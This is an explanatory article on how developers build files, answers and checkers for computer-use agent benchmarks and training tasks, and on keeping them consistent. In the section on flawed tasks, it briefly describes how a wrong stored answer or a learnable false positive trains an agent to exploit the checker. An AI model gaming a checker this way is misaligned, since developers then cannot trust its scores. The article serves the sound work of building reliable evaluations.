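# Generating test files for computer-use agents with language models, and keeping them consistent with the right answer

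## What a computer-use task is made of

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and sometimes typed commands. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar as examples. Developers measure such agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. A tester starts a computer in a known state, gives the agent a request in ordinary language, lets it work, and then examines the state of the computer. The computer is usually a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, so that the agent cannot do lasting damage and the tester can reset the machine for the next attempt.

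A small task of this kind might read:

> In invoices.xlsx, find the unpaid invoices over $1,000 dated March 2026 and write their total in cell H1.

Someone who knows spreadsheets could finish the task in a few minutes. Turning it into a test takes longer, because the file it refers to doesn't exist yet and nobody has worked out the total.

### The four parts

The sentence is the *instruction*. The agent reads it and has to get everything else from the machine.

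The *initial state* is everything on the test machine when the agent starts: files, settings, open programs and accounts. For the invoice task, it has to include a spreadsheet program and a workbook called exactly invoices.xlsx, saved where the agent can find it. The workbook needs columns for each invoice's amount, date and payment status, and cell H1 has to be free. A *seed file* is a file that the tester puts on the machine because the task depends on it. One or two are often enough. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.3 seed files per task across 1,000 generated tasks in 33 desktop applications.

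The *ground truth* is the set of outcomes that count as correct. An outcome may be a number, a record or a finished file, and a task often has more than one correct outcome. For example, the instruction allows an agent either to type the invoice total into H1 or to enter a formula that calculates it.

The *checker* is the program that checks whether the agent completed the task, or how much of it, by inspecting the result. In the invoice example, it would open the saved workbook, read cell H1 and compare the value with the correct total.

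Researchers usually write a task as three items. Wei and colleagues use (*x*, *e*, *c*), where *x* is the instruction, *e* a procedure that sets up the machine and *c* a set of criteria that a program can check. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses (*t*, *s*, *r*), where *t* is the instruction, *s* the initial state and *r* a function that gives the machine's resulting state a score between 0 and 1. In both versions, the last item contains the ground truth. It helps to distinguish this stored answer from the code that compares results against it, because either can be wrong while the other is correct.

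Checkers also differ in how they combine checks into a score. Wei and colleagues compute a reward *R* = *N*<sub>pass</sub> / *N*<sub>total</sub>, the share of a task's checks that pass. Suppose the invoice task had four checks: the workbook still exists, H1 holds a number, the number is right, and no other cell has changed. An agent that wrote the wrong total would get 3/4, and an agent that did nothing would get 2/4. Wei and colleagues also report a stricter success rate that counts a task only if every check passes, so neither agent would get credit.

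Some benchmarks use a *model judge*, a language or vision-language model that grades a run instead of a checker or alongside one. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 181 office tasks on Windows, uses a model judge to grade the final result and several intermediate goals. With a judge, nobody has to write inspection code for each task. However, Wei and colleagues warn that a judge may approve a result that looks plausible in a screenshot when the underlying file is wrong. For example, it could easily miss two swapped digits in H1.

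### OSWorld's tasks, made by hand

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, with everyday programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and Thunderbird. Testers may leave out eight tasks that need Google Drive, according to the project page, so some scores cover only 361. The researchers took many of the requests from forums, tutorials and how-to sites. They used the public file that came with a request if there was one, and otherwise recreated the file as realistically as they could.

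They then wrote a configuration file for each task, which told the test software what to do before and after the agent's turn. For the invoice task the sequence would run roughly like this:

1. The software starts a virtual machine from a snapshot, a stored copy of a computer's complete condition.
2. It downloads invoices.xlsx onto the machine and opens it in the spreadsheet program.
3. The agent works until it declares that it has finished or runs out of steps.
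4. The software does any necessary tidying up, such as saving the open workbook.
5. A "getter" function extracts what matters, here the contents of H1.
6. An "evaluator" function compares that with the expected value and returns a score.

For step 2, the builders added files and commands to a common snapshot, because a separate snapshot for each task would have taken up gigabytes. Step 4 matters more than it seems to, because an agent may type the correct total and never save the workbook.

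The score depends only on the final state. The research group Epoch AI points out in a review of OSWorld that an agent is not penalized for reaching the right state in an unexpected way. It could filter the invoices by hand, write a formula or run a Python script.

Building the 369 tasks took nine computer science students more than three months. Xie and colleagues put the total at about 1,800 hours, including 400 hours of double-checking. Setting up the initial state took about an hour per task, and writing and examining the checker took about two. The total averages nearly five hours per task, while people unfamiliar with the tasks finished them in a median time of 112 seconds. The builders could not reuse much, because the tasks needed 134 different evaluation functions. Wei and colleagues, who set out to automate this work, call the manual steps tedious, specific to each application and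 hard to standardise.

In OSWorld, two authors who had not prepared a given task attempted it to find unclear wording and faulty checkers. A *solvable task* is one for which some permitted sequence of actions leads from the initial state to a correct outcome, and most tasks ought to be solvable. OSWorld deliberately includes 30 unsolvable tasks, many of which ask for a feature that the program does not have. On these tasks, the agent gets credit for declaring the task infeasible.

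### Why builders turned to language models

Agents quickly got better at these tasks. The best model that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 completed 12.24% of them. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version from July 2025. The paper's successor benchmark has 108 much longer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of 27 scoring checkpoints. Three months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on it. A benchmark that takes months to build can therefore become much less useful within a year or two.

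Training created a much larger demand for tasks. Developers increasingly improve agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and adjusts its behaviour. This method needs an instruction, an initial state and a checker, so a task built for testing can also be used for training. Real computers are poorly suited to this practice. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, note that real systems are hard to reset, that online services change, and that an agent's experiments may have unintended consequences.

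CUA-Gym contains 32,112 training tasks, far more than OSWorld. If each took five hours to make, people would need about 160,000 hours to make them all, or about eighty years of full-time work for one person.

Language models can write both files and code, so task builders began using them for the time-consuming work. Li and colleagues describe manual preparation as a labour-intensive bottleneck. In their system, people review proposed tasks, and a language model then writes the spreadsheets, documents and scripts that the accepted tasks require. In *EvoCUA* (2026), a training project, a model writes each instruction together with a program that checks the result. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a computer-use model trained partly on generated multi-stage tasks with results that a program can verify.

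*OSWorld 2.0* reports that task proposals from a language model had unrealistic input files, shallow workflows that strung together unrelated operations, and designs that failed to anticipate other valid solutions. The model was kept as a source of ideas, while trained annotators produced about 90% of the final tasks. These criticisms concern workflows that take a person an hour or more, so they apply less to a task with a single workbook.

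### One flaw, two kinds of damage

An evaluation task measures what an agent can do, so an error in the task makes that measurement wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark score as the output of a pipeline, not a direct observation of capability. A fault at any stage of the pipeline carries through to the agent's score. A *false negative* is a correct result that the checker marks as failure, and a *false positive* is a wrong result that it marks as success. In a benchmark of 369 tasks, one faulty task can change an agent's overall score by at most 0.27 percentage points, but the errors from several faulty tasks can add up.

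In training, the same error changes the agent. Wang and colleagues use a common method that compares each attempt with others at the same task:

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the score of attempt *i*, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive *A*<sub>i</sub> more likely and those with a negative *A*<sub>i</sub> less likely.

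Suppose the stored total for the invoice task wrongly includes invoices that customers have paid. An agent makes eight attempts. In seven, it counts only unpaid invoices, gets the right total and scores 0. In the other, it overlooks the word "unpaid", matches the stored total and scores 1. The mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The incorrect attempt therefore receives a value of about +2.65 and each correct attempt about −0.38, which trains the agent to ignore payment status.

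An impossible task counts as a failure for every agent that attempts it in an evaluation. In training, all eight attempts score 0, so none differs from the mean. The agent learns nothing from the group, and the developer has wasted the computing time.

How much harm incorrect rewards do to training depends on the pattern of errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, finds that random checker errors mostly slow learning down, while false positives that a model can learn to trigger can halt its progress or make its performance collapse. Most of the training results in the survey come from mathematics and code, so the size of the effect in computer use is less certain. Generated tasks are still a particular concern because a language model that writes thousands of workbooks may make the same mistake in many of them, and an agent can learn to exploit a repeated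 mistake.

Model judges introduce their own errors into training. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) treats a vision-based judge's verdict as a noisy yes-or-no signal and corrects the reward for the noise. This helps when someone has estimated the judge's error rates, but a wrong total stored in one task is harder to correct for because nobody knows it is there.

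### Files that open and still spoil the task

The central difficulty with generated files is that such a flaw may not be visible. A version of invoices.xlsx can open without an error, have sensible headings and believable company names, and still be unusable for the task. Its only date column might give the payment due date, so nobody can tell which invoices were issued in March. It might lack a payment status. Or the rows might be correct, but the stored total might come from an earlier draft of them.

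A *matching record* is a row or item that meets every condition in the instruction, which here means an unpaid invoice for over $1,000 dated March 2026. A *non-matching record* fails at least one condition. A *near-miss record* fails exactly one, such as a March 2026 invoice for over $1,000 that has been paid. *Filler* is material that the builder adds for bulk or realism and that should not affect the answer, such as a column of telephone numbers. A task is *consistent* when its instruction, initial state, ground truth and checker agree.

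Builders can test for this before they release a task. A *reference solution* is a script or recorded procedure that produces a correct outcome. Running it gives a *finished state*, a copy of the machine as it should look after the task is done correctly, which the checker should accept. A *trial run* is an agent's attempt at a new task, made to test the task rather than the agent. Wang, Lu and colleagues use both finished states and trial runs, because ambiguous or impossible instructions may go unnoticed until an agent tries to follow them.

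Files and answers that people prepare by hand can disagree too. Epoch AI's reviewers judged about a tenth of OSWorld's tasks to be seriously flawed, even after a major round of corrections. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the agent has to export a table of prices, fill the empty values with the average, find what the instruction calls the "medium" price and save it in a text file. The stored answer is 24.93, but the reviewers calculated 25.27.

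## How language models produce the files

Builders have four common ways to produce a file such as invoices.xlsx:

- A language model writes the content itself, row by row or paragraph by paragraph.
- A language model writes a script, and running the script builds the file.
- Code fills a template with chosen values, such as names, prices and dates.
- Someone takes a real document and replaces some of its values with invented ones.

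The methods differ mainly in what decides the values in the file, and that affects which mistakes are likely.

### WindowsWorld: the model writes the content

WindowsWorld, the office benchmark from Li and colleagues, is the clearest example of direct writing. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 proposes its tasks. The model receives one of 16 *personas*, such as an accountant or a software engineer, along with the programs that person uses and some typical jobs. The accountant persona could lead it to propose the invoice task. For each task, the model returns a structured record with the instruction in English and Chinese, the programs involved, the preconditions, any files to create and the criteria for success. It should list files only for tasks that need existing ones, such as filtering employee_data.xlsx, and not for tasks like writing a new Word document. The criteria can include specific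 values only if the instruction gives them, so the invoice total has not been written down at this point.

A *refiner* then processes the proposals in four steps:

1. It removes near-duplicates. It converts each instruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and prunes instructions whose lists have a cosine similarity above 0.85, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.
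2. It tests whether web addresses work, and compares the file names in the instruction with the list of files to create. If the instruction mentions invoices.xlsx and the list does not, it flags the task.
3. It uses a language model to turn preconditions that describe actions into descriptions of states. "Open file X" becomes a statement that file X exists at a given path and is accessible.
4. It rewrites the success criteria so that each one is unambiguous and observable.

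The third step matters because "open invoices.xlsx" leaves it unclear whether the setup software or the agent should open the workbook. Software can check whether a file exists before the agent starts.

Four human reviewers then rejected tasks that had ambiguous instructions or subjective criteria, or that needed software or services the test machine could not provide. The files did not exist yet, so a reviewer could notice that "dated March 2026" might refer to the issue date or the due date, but not that the workbook had no date column.

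Only then does a language model write the files. It receives the file's name and type, a description of the required content, and the task instruction. The content has to satisfy the instruction and include any departments, names or thresholds that the instruction mentions. The prompt adds rules for each type of file:

- Text files, including notes, configuration files and Python scripts, must have correct syntax and directly support the task.
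- For a spreadsheet, the model must return JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, with a "columns" field and a "data" field. The rows must include both matching and non-matching records, so that the agent has something to select. The recommended size is 15 to 25 rows.
- For a Word document, the model writes text with simple Markdown marks for headings, lists and emphasis, and includes everything that the instruction requires.

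The output for the invoice task might begin like this:

```json
{
  "columns": ["Invoice", "Customer", "Amount", "Issued", "Status"],
  "data": [
    ["INV-1041", "Harrow Ltd", 1240.00, "2026-03-04", "Unpaid"],
    ["INV-1042", "Pell & Sons", 1875.50, "2026-03-11", "Paid"],
    ["INV-1043", "Orrin Foods", 960.00, "2026-03-19", "Unpaid"]
  ]
}
```

Ordinary code has to turn this text into a workbook, and the conversion can introduce errors. JSON has no date type, so "2026-03-04" arrives as text. Unless the code converts it to a date, the spreadsheet program's date filter will not list it under March. If the model writes an amount as the string "$1,240.00", that may become text too, and a SUM over the column would then leave it out without an error message.

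These formats also limit what the files can contain. A list of columns and rows cannot specify cell colours or a second sheet, and Markdown cannot express tracked changes. The prompt has no rules for images, but one example task asks the agent to crop logo_raw.png, so image files must come from somewhere else.

Li and colleagues do not report that anyone checked the content of the finished files. They say annotators filtered instructions and validated the intermediate goals. Two annotators also graded agents' runs on 100 tasks to test the model judge, and they might have noticed an unusable workbook while doing so. The caption to the file-writing prompt describes the resulting files as consistent with the instructions. The rules aim for that consistency, but the paper does not measure how often the model followed them. Since the system also merges files that several tasks need, one bad workbook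 could spoil more than one task.

### Scripts that build the file

In the second method, the model writes a program that creates the file. An early example is *Iterative Tool Usage Exploration for Multimodal Agents via Step-wise Preference Tuning*, in which Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained agents to use tools such as web search. A model wrote a request, listed the files the request would need, and then wrote Python code to produce the documents, slides, spreadsheets or PDFs. Images came from existing datasets. The researchers started with the request because a sufficiently varied collection of files is hard to assemble in advance, and because starting from files can lead to unnatural requests and sets of largely unrelated files.

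Wang and colleagues use scripts to set up the tasks in CUA-Gym. Each instruction comes with a list of the people, files and application states the machine must contain. A coding agent reads both and writes a program called initial_setup.py, which the system runs on a virtual machine. For the invoice task, the program would create the workbook, save it in the right folder and open it in LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program. One condition for accepting the task is that the program finishes without an error.

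A script gives the builder more control than a JSON table does. A loop can write 2,000 invoices as easily as 20, and the code can add formulas, colours, charts and extra sheets. A reviewer can read the script to see where a value came from, change one line and run it again. The script can also add up the matching invoices as it writes them.

A script can run without an error and still produce the wrong file. For example, a model might write a script that dates each invoice up to 60 days before the day the script runs. If it runs in early April 2026, the workbook will contain the March invoices the task needs. If someone rebuilds the task in September, the workbook will have no March invoices.

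### Templates with chosen values

*EvoCUA* uses a method called parametric synthesis, in which code produces batches of Word, Excel and PDF files by varying names, prices, dates and similar values. Once the files exist, a vision-language model writes an instruction to fit them. The same model writes the expected result and the code that checks it. The system runs this code in an isolated test environment, returns any error messages and output files to the model, and repeats the process until the code works and passes quality checks.

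Templates offer the most direct control over the answer, because the builder can make "number of unpaid March invoices over $1,000" a setting. This is safer than leaving the number to chance. Suppose code fills 20 rows at random, with each month equally likely, half the invoices unpaid and 40% of them over $1,000. The probability that a given row matches is

1/12 × 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/60

and the probability that none of the 20 rows matches is (59/60)<sup>20</sup>, or about 71%. Most of these workbooks would have a correct total of zero. The generator should instead create a fixed number of matching rows and then fill in the others.

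Files made from a template resemble one another, so an agent that practises on thousands of workbooks with "Amount" in column C may learn to always look in column C. *EvoCUA* varies the layouts as well as the values, and its developers add images, audio and complex slides from the internet because they found purely synthetic templates too sterile. A mistake in a template also affects the whole batch. For example, the generator may write "Payed" in every workbook where the instruction uses "Paid".

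### Real documents

Real documents have the odd layouts and clutter that templates lack. Wu, Ai and colleagues (2026) built *OS-Marathon*, a benchmark of 100 long, repetitive tasks, such as filing an expense report from a stack of receipts. They collected travel bookings, insurance policies and student papers from public websites, kept each document's layout, and replaced names, policy numbers, account numbers and other task-related details with invented ones.

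They could not edit photographed receipts and scanned PDFs in the same way, so they recorded any extra details the task needed, such as the payment method, and anonymised the sensitive regions. People made the edits by hand. Data collection took about three months. Three annotators cross-checked every annotation, and five other people attempted the finished tasks. A language model could suggest the invented values, but an editor would still have to replace each old value everywhere it appears. If someone changes the nightly rate on a hotel bill and leaves the old total, the document contains two possible answers.

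Another option is to leave the documents unchanged and write requests to suit them. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this for 45 Ubuntu applications in *OS-Helix*. They take spreadsheets, documents, videos, drawings and other files, mostly from public datasets, and record which applications can open each file type, such as LibreOffice Impress and WPS Presentation for .pptx files. Each application also has a fixed version and a set of launch commands. The programming editor PyCharm, for example, starts empty about 10% of the time and otherwise starts with a file or project.

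The system opens a file and keeps a separate copy of the original, away from the agent, for the checker to use later. A model explores the open file by clicking and scrolling, without changing anything, and proposes an instruction based on what it finds. This largely avoids requests for information that the file doesn't contain. But a builder who wants a workbook of unpaid March invoices depends on the collection already having a suitable one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may be infeasible.

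*GraphForge* (2026) starts with a type of work and an occupation and has a search agent find a public case with the necessary files. Its software removes exact duplicates and invalid files. It then gives each remaining file a role that the working agent never sees, such as "central to the task" or "plausible but not applicable".

Most of the recent systems still rely on generated material. Yang and colleagues compared eleven systems for generating computer-use tasks and credited four of them, including their own, with using authentic or realistic files at scale.

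### Workbooks that change when someone opens them

A file can have the right content and still fail because of how a program stored it. The best-documented example involves openpyxl, a Python library that many scripts use to read and write Excel workbooks.

An Excel file normally stores both a cell's formula and the result from the last time a program calculated it. The library writes the formula but doesn't calculate it, so the result is missing. Suppose a setup script fills the invoice workbook's Amount column with formulas that multiply quantity by price. An agent that opens the file in LibreOffice sees ordinary amounts, because LibreOffice calculates them. An agent that reads the same file with Python gets the text of the formulas or, if it asks for the stored results, empty cells. Opening and saving the workbook in a spreadsheet program stores the results, so a builder who inspects the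 file this way can repair it without noticing that it was broken.

The same gap can make a checker reject correct work. If an agent uses openpyxl to put a correct formula in H1, a checker that looks for a stored number will find nothing. Developers have dealt with this in different ways:

- *SheetAlign* (2026) recalculates finished workbooks in Microsoft Excel before comparing them with the reference.
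- *HybridCUA* (2026) advises its agent to write plain numbers instead of formulas. This works for the invoice total, but not for a task that asks for a formula.
- *SkillFlow* (2026) includes a script for machines without LibreOffice that inserts the missing results into the workbook's underlying XML. Its instructions warn against running the repair repeatedly, because that can turn formulas into plain values.

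Wang and colleagues keep a guide for each application that their coding agents read before writing any scripts. A model drafts the guide from the application's documentation. The developers then look through the records of rejected tasks and add the mistakes that keep coming up. The guide for LibreOffice Calc has twelve of these "bitter lessons", including the missing formula results. Several others could spoil a task without causing an error message:

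- If a script gives a fill colour as 4472C4, openpyxl stores it as 004472C4, where the two leading zeros mean fully transparent. A request to add up "the blue rows" may then refer to rows that do not look blue.
- Setting a filter records which cells it covers but does not hide any rows. A task that is supposed to start with a filtered list may start with the whole list.
- When a script merges several cells, only the top-left one keeps its content. Anything that the script had put in the others is gone.
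- The library cannot create a pivot table, a type of summary table. A task about one has to start from a file that already contains it.

### Text files, scripts and settings

Programs can differ in how they read the same plain text file. Milsom (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, created 28 files for a simulated finance office, most of them tables and short texts. He described the headings, units and simple rules in ordinary language, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high drafted the content. In early trials, some files failed to open because they mixed encodings and line endings.

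An encoding determines which bytes represent each character. In the older Windows-1252 encoding, the pound sign is a single byte that is invalid on its own in UTF-8, the usual modern standard, so a Python script that reads the file as UTF-8 will stop at the first "£". Some UTF-8 files begin with an invisible marker, which a program may read as part of the first column's name. The program then can't find a column called "Date", even though a person can see one in the file. Windows and Linux also mark the ends of lines differently, and a Linux shell script with Windows line endings may not start.

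Milsom converted every file to UTF-8 without a byte order mark, used Linux line endings throughout, and applied one set of rules for commas and quotation marks in the tables. This removed the errors, which had come from the files' encoding and formatting rather than their content.

JSON is stricter still, because one extra comma after the last item makes a standard parser reject the whole file. In one example task from Li and colleagues, the agent has to open config.json in VS Code, format it with the built-in tool and save it. The result must be valid JSON with standard indentation. If the model that wrote config.json left a syntax error in it, formatting alone cannot produce a valid file. If the model wrote valid JSON and indented it neatly, as models often do by default, the task is complete before the agent starts. The rule that text files must have correct syntax prevents the first fault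 but not the second.

A script that serves as a seed file has to run on the test machine, not just on the builder's. It may need a library that the test machine lacks, or refer to a Windows folder on a Linux system. If the agent's job is to fix a bug, the script should fail because of that bug, not because of a missing library. The builder can't reliably find these problems by reading the code, and needs to run the script in the environment the agent will use.

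Even a setup script that finishes normally may leave the machine in the wrong state. The virtual machines that Wang and colleagues use have no physical monitor, so a script has to specify a virtual display for each program it opens. Otherwise, the program fails to open and gives no error message. The invoice workbook would be in the right folder, and the script would pass the test of finishing without an error, but the agent would see an empty desktop. The guide therefore gives the coding agents a launch function with the display already set.

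Setup scripts for web applications can cause a similar problem. CUA-Gym includes imitation websites that store an initial and a current version of their data, and checkers compare the two. A setup script normally loads the starting data with the command "set". A similar command, "set_current", changes only the current version. If the script loads an inbox with "set_current", the checker may count every message in it as one the agent added.

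A file's name can also conflict with the machine's settings. Some WindowsWorld files have Chinese names, and Li and colleagues found that agents sometimes failed to open files when a Chinese input method was active. The software that typed for the agent sent separate keystrokes, which the input method converted into other characters, so the agent could not reliably type a file's name.

### The four methods compared

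Builders can combine the methods. For example, a script can start from a real document, or a template can leave one paragraph for a model to write. The table below lists what each method controls best and where it is most likely to go wrong.

| Method | What decides the values | Good control over | Typical failure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct writing | The model, one value at a time | Wording and subject matter of short files | Rows don't fit the request, or numbers and dates become text | Li and colleagues, WindowsWorld |
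| Script | Code that the model writes for one task | File features, size and starting state of the machine | The code runs but builds the wrong file | Wang and colleagues, CUA-Gym |
| Template | Settings in reusable code | Number of matching rows and the resulting answer | Files look alike, and one mistake affects the whole batch | *EvoCUA* |
| Edited real document | The original, plus invented replacements | Realistic layout and clutter | An old value remains somewhere in the document | Wu and colleagues, OS-Marathon |

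## What it means for files to agree with the right answer

A task is consistent if it meets four conditions on the instruction *x*, the initial state *s*, the set *A* of correct outcomes and the checker *c*. The table lists each condition beside a fault in the invoice task that would violate it.

| Condition | Fault in the invoice task | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Everything that *x* refers to exists in *s* | The workbook has no payment status column | Nobody can tell which invoices are unpaid |
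| 2. *x* and *s* together fix *A* | The instruction asks for "recent" invoices instead of those dated March 2026 | Several totals are defensible, but the builder stored only one |
| 3. Some permitted actions lead from *s* to an outcome in *A* | The sheet is locked, and the agent does not have the password | The agent can work out the total but cannot enter it |
| 4. *c* accepts exactly the outcomes in *A* | The checker reads H2 instead of H1 | An agent that follows the instruction fails |

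The second condition allows *A* to contain more than one outcome, such as a typed total and a formula in H1, as long as careful readers of the instruction, looking at the same files, would accept the same outcomes.

*A* does not depend on what the builder believes. The instruction and the files determine it, and the builder stores a value that is supposed to match. If the stored total is wrong, the task fails the fourth condition even when the code that reads H1 has no bug. In symbols, the checker should satisfy

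*c*(*o*) = 1 if and only if *o* ∈ *A*

for every outcome *o* that an agent could produce, where 1 means full marks. False negatives and false positives are the two ways to break this rule.

The third condition depends on the rules of the test as well as the files. A Python script can often edit a workbook directly and ignore the sheet's protection, so the locked sheet stops an agent that has to use the spreadsheet program but might not stop one that is allowed to run scripts.

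*PhoneWorld* (2026), which generates tasks in imitation phone apps, sets similar requirements. The apps must contain everything a request mentions, support every operation it needs, and show whether it succeeded. A task could meet all three requirements and still have two defensible answers.

The builder of a deliberately impossible task must also check that it really is impossible. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) generates fictional companies and tests agents with questions about the companies' data. A language model proposes some questions that are meant to be unanswerable from the data, and must name the table or column that an answer would require. A validator rejects a question if the database contains that information.

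### Realism and difficulty

A consistent task can be unrealistic. Even if the customers in the invoice workbook are called "Customer 1" to "Customer 20" and every amount ends in 00, the total can still be checked as right or wrong.

In *SynthCorp*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) describe a Google system that simulates businesses to produce test data. They measure the data's realism separately from its correctness. In their largest simulation, a chain of coffee shops, 82% to 100% of each day's receipts from the eighth day onward are timestamped 06:00. This is unrealistic, but a question about daily revenue still has an exact answer. The researchers consider realistic values much less important than realistic structure for their purposes, because their tasks mostly test whether an agent can find the right table and the right business rule.

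Realistic files can also be inconsistent with a task. A real invoice ledger might have three date columns and some partly paid invoices, so "unpaid invoices dated March 2026" could mean several things. Wei and colleagues list a realistic starting environment, a reachable goal, and a result that a program can check as separate requirements.

Difficulty is easy to confuse with inconsistency because both lower scores. A workbook with 2,000 rows makes the invoice task harder and a missing status column makes it impossible, but a table of results shows both only as failures. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the benchmark paper, sets four conditions for its questions. Three make the questions fair: the evidence must be available to the agent, and the answer must be unique and exact. The fourth, that the obvious answer must be wrong, makes them hard.

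A task that is complete before the agent starts, like the one with the neatly formatted config.json, can still meet all four conditions. In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues prevent this by comparing the final state with the initial one. For example, one of their shared functions returns only the rows added during the agent's attempt.

### Ways to obtain the right answer

A builder can choose the answer and then plant records that produce it. For a total of $7,450, a generator could write three unpaid March invoices for $1,240, $2,310 and $3,900, and then fill the rest of the sheet. The danger is in the rest of the sheet. Under the assumptions of the earlier template example, a randomly filled row has a 1 in 60 chance of matching the request. The chance that 15 such rows include at least one extra match is

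1 − (59/60)<sup>15</sup> ≈ 22%

and the stored total would then be too low. Gruenbaum and colleagues avoid this by planting matching and near-miss records but computing the answer from all the rows once the table is complete. Any accidental match then counts.

The same approach works for documents. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) first puts the facts in a database, then generates the documents from it. For a collection of leases, the database records the parties, dates, amounts, and which clauses each lease contains or lacks. A query can then compute an answer such as a landlord's total monthly rent. The writing step can still change a figure or leave out a clause, so the documents the agent sees may lead to a different answer from the one computed from the database.

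Alternatively, the builder can finish the records first and get the answer by running code on them. Gruenbaum and colleagues write templates for questions about business software, each pairing a question's wording with a calculation. Code then fills in a company's details and calculates the answer from the company's records.

*Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reverses the usual order by producing each answer before its question, using up to 64 tables of data about a fictional bicycle factory. A model reads descriptions of some of the tables and writes a query, and the software runs it. The model then writes a question that the result answers, so every answer comes from running a program.

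Code that runs correctly can still give the wrong answer to the question:

- The question and the code may differ. A query might select March invoices from every year, while the question says "March 2026".
- The code may mishandle empty cells. In SQL, the standard language for database queries, a filter for rows where the status is not "Paid" leaves out rows with no status at all. Zhang and colleagues had to allow for this in a banking task, where ordinary transfers had no code in the column that the query filtered.
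- The code may use information that the agent cannot see. An early question by Gruenbaum and colleagues required matching recorded calls to customers. The calculation used an internal identifier, but the only identifier that both systems showed to agents was an email address. An audit that reads each fact back through the agent's own tools found the problem.

Gruenbaum and colleagues also require each question to state its definitions and how to break ties. If two accounts tie for the largest value and the question implies a single answer, they leave that question out for that company.

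A builder can also store the answer as a finished state, from which the checker takes its expected values. This suits tasks with no single number to store, such as formatting a report. However, a finished state is only one member of *A*. If it contains a typed total and the checker requires an exact copy, an agent that enters a correct formula fails. The builder still has to decide which differences matter. The reference solution may also have followed the wrong rule.

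The starting files and the solution can also disagree if a builder makes them separately. *CrossEnv* (2026), which generates tasks that span several applications, plans the initial data and the reference actions together. Every record that the actions read, change or delete must exist at the start or come from an earlier action. Records the agent is supposed to create must not exist yet.

The simplest method is to have one model generate both the file and the answer. If the builder trusts the result, this requires no extra code or second copy of the machine.

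### Can a model state the answer to a file it wrote?

It seems that it should. The model invented the invoices, so it ought to know which ones are unpaid. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The model has every record available when it gives the answer.
2. It applies each condition in the instruction to each record correctly.
3. It counts or adds the matching records correctly.
4. It understands the instruction as a careful user would.
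5. The file that the agent opens contains the records that the model wrote.

The first premise holds when a model writes 20 rows itself and then gives their total in the same conversation. It fails when the model writes a script that draws the amounts at random, because the model never sees them. The fifth premise can fail during conversion or later editing. For example, when WindowsWorld merges files, rows from one task could add an unpaid March invoice to another.

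The best evidence for the second and third premises comes from agents answering questions about large sets of records. In their follow-up paper, Gruenbaum and colleagues tested models on 27 questions for which the question or a company document stated every necessary rule. GPT-6 Astra answered 8 correctly when it could not run code and 24 when it could run Python. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 1 to 22.

These figures overstate the problem for a small workbook. The company had 3,000 support tickets, most questions required several values, and each model made only one attempt per question in each setting. A strong model would probably total five invoices correctly nearly every time. But even if a model got 99% of its totals right, a collection the size of CUA-Gym would contain about 320 wrong ones. A few lines of code can add the numbers reliably, so there is little reason to accept these errors.

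The fourth premise is harder to ensure. Suppose a model takes "dated March 2026" to mean the due date. It writes several invoices with March due dates, leaves some unpaid, and adds up the unpaid ones. Its file and answer agree, but an agent that uses the issue date gets a different total. If the same model writes code to calculate the answer, the code will probably filter on the due date too. If asked to check its work, the model may just repeat the misreading.

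Unlike an outside reader, the model can record whether each row is meant to match. It could label each row "match" or "non-match" as it writes, and separate code could then check the labels against the actual dates, amounts and statuses. A disagreement would reveal a mistake in the row or the label. It would reveal a misreading of the instruction only if the code were based on a different reading.

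### SynthCorp: answers traced to a record of events

SynthCorp tries to settle such disputes with a log that the tested agents never see. SynthCorp simulates events in a business, such as daily sales or a change of policy, and uses them to produce tables and documents. The log records every operation. In one example, a coffee shop starts recording customers' milk choices on the third day, and the log shows that this is why the milk column is empty for earlier sales.

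The system produced seven collections of company data with 256 tasks. The agents answer questions by writing database queries, usually after finding a business rule in a document, so these are not tests of mouse and keyboard use. Each task has a reference program, a query whose result is the stored answer. The process for making one is roughly as follows:

1. A language model receives a hint from a simulated event, along with the affected tables and documents. It writes a question and a candidate program.
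2. Agents based on several different models write their own queries and compare each part of the candidate with the log and the documents.
3. If their answers differ, one agent defends the candidate and others criticise it, citing logged events. A judge agent keeps the program, adopts a revision or declares the question ambiguous. The debate lasts up to five rounds.
4. A separate audit compares the program with the log. For example, it adds rows to an outdated copy of a table and confirms that the answer stays the same, which shows that the program does not read the outdated copy.

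When a question has two valid readings, the agents add details to it. One task involved removing a 7.25% tax from sales totals. Rounding each receipt and rounding only the final sum gave answers that differed by $0.24 to $0.35, so the question had to specify which method to use. The audit discards tasks that break its rules, but it cannot settle every remaining answer, and some tasks stay in the benchmark labeled "unverified".

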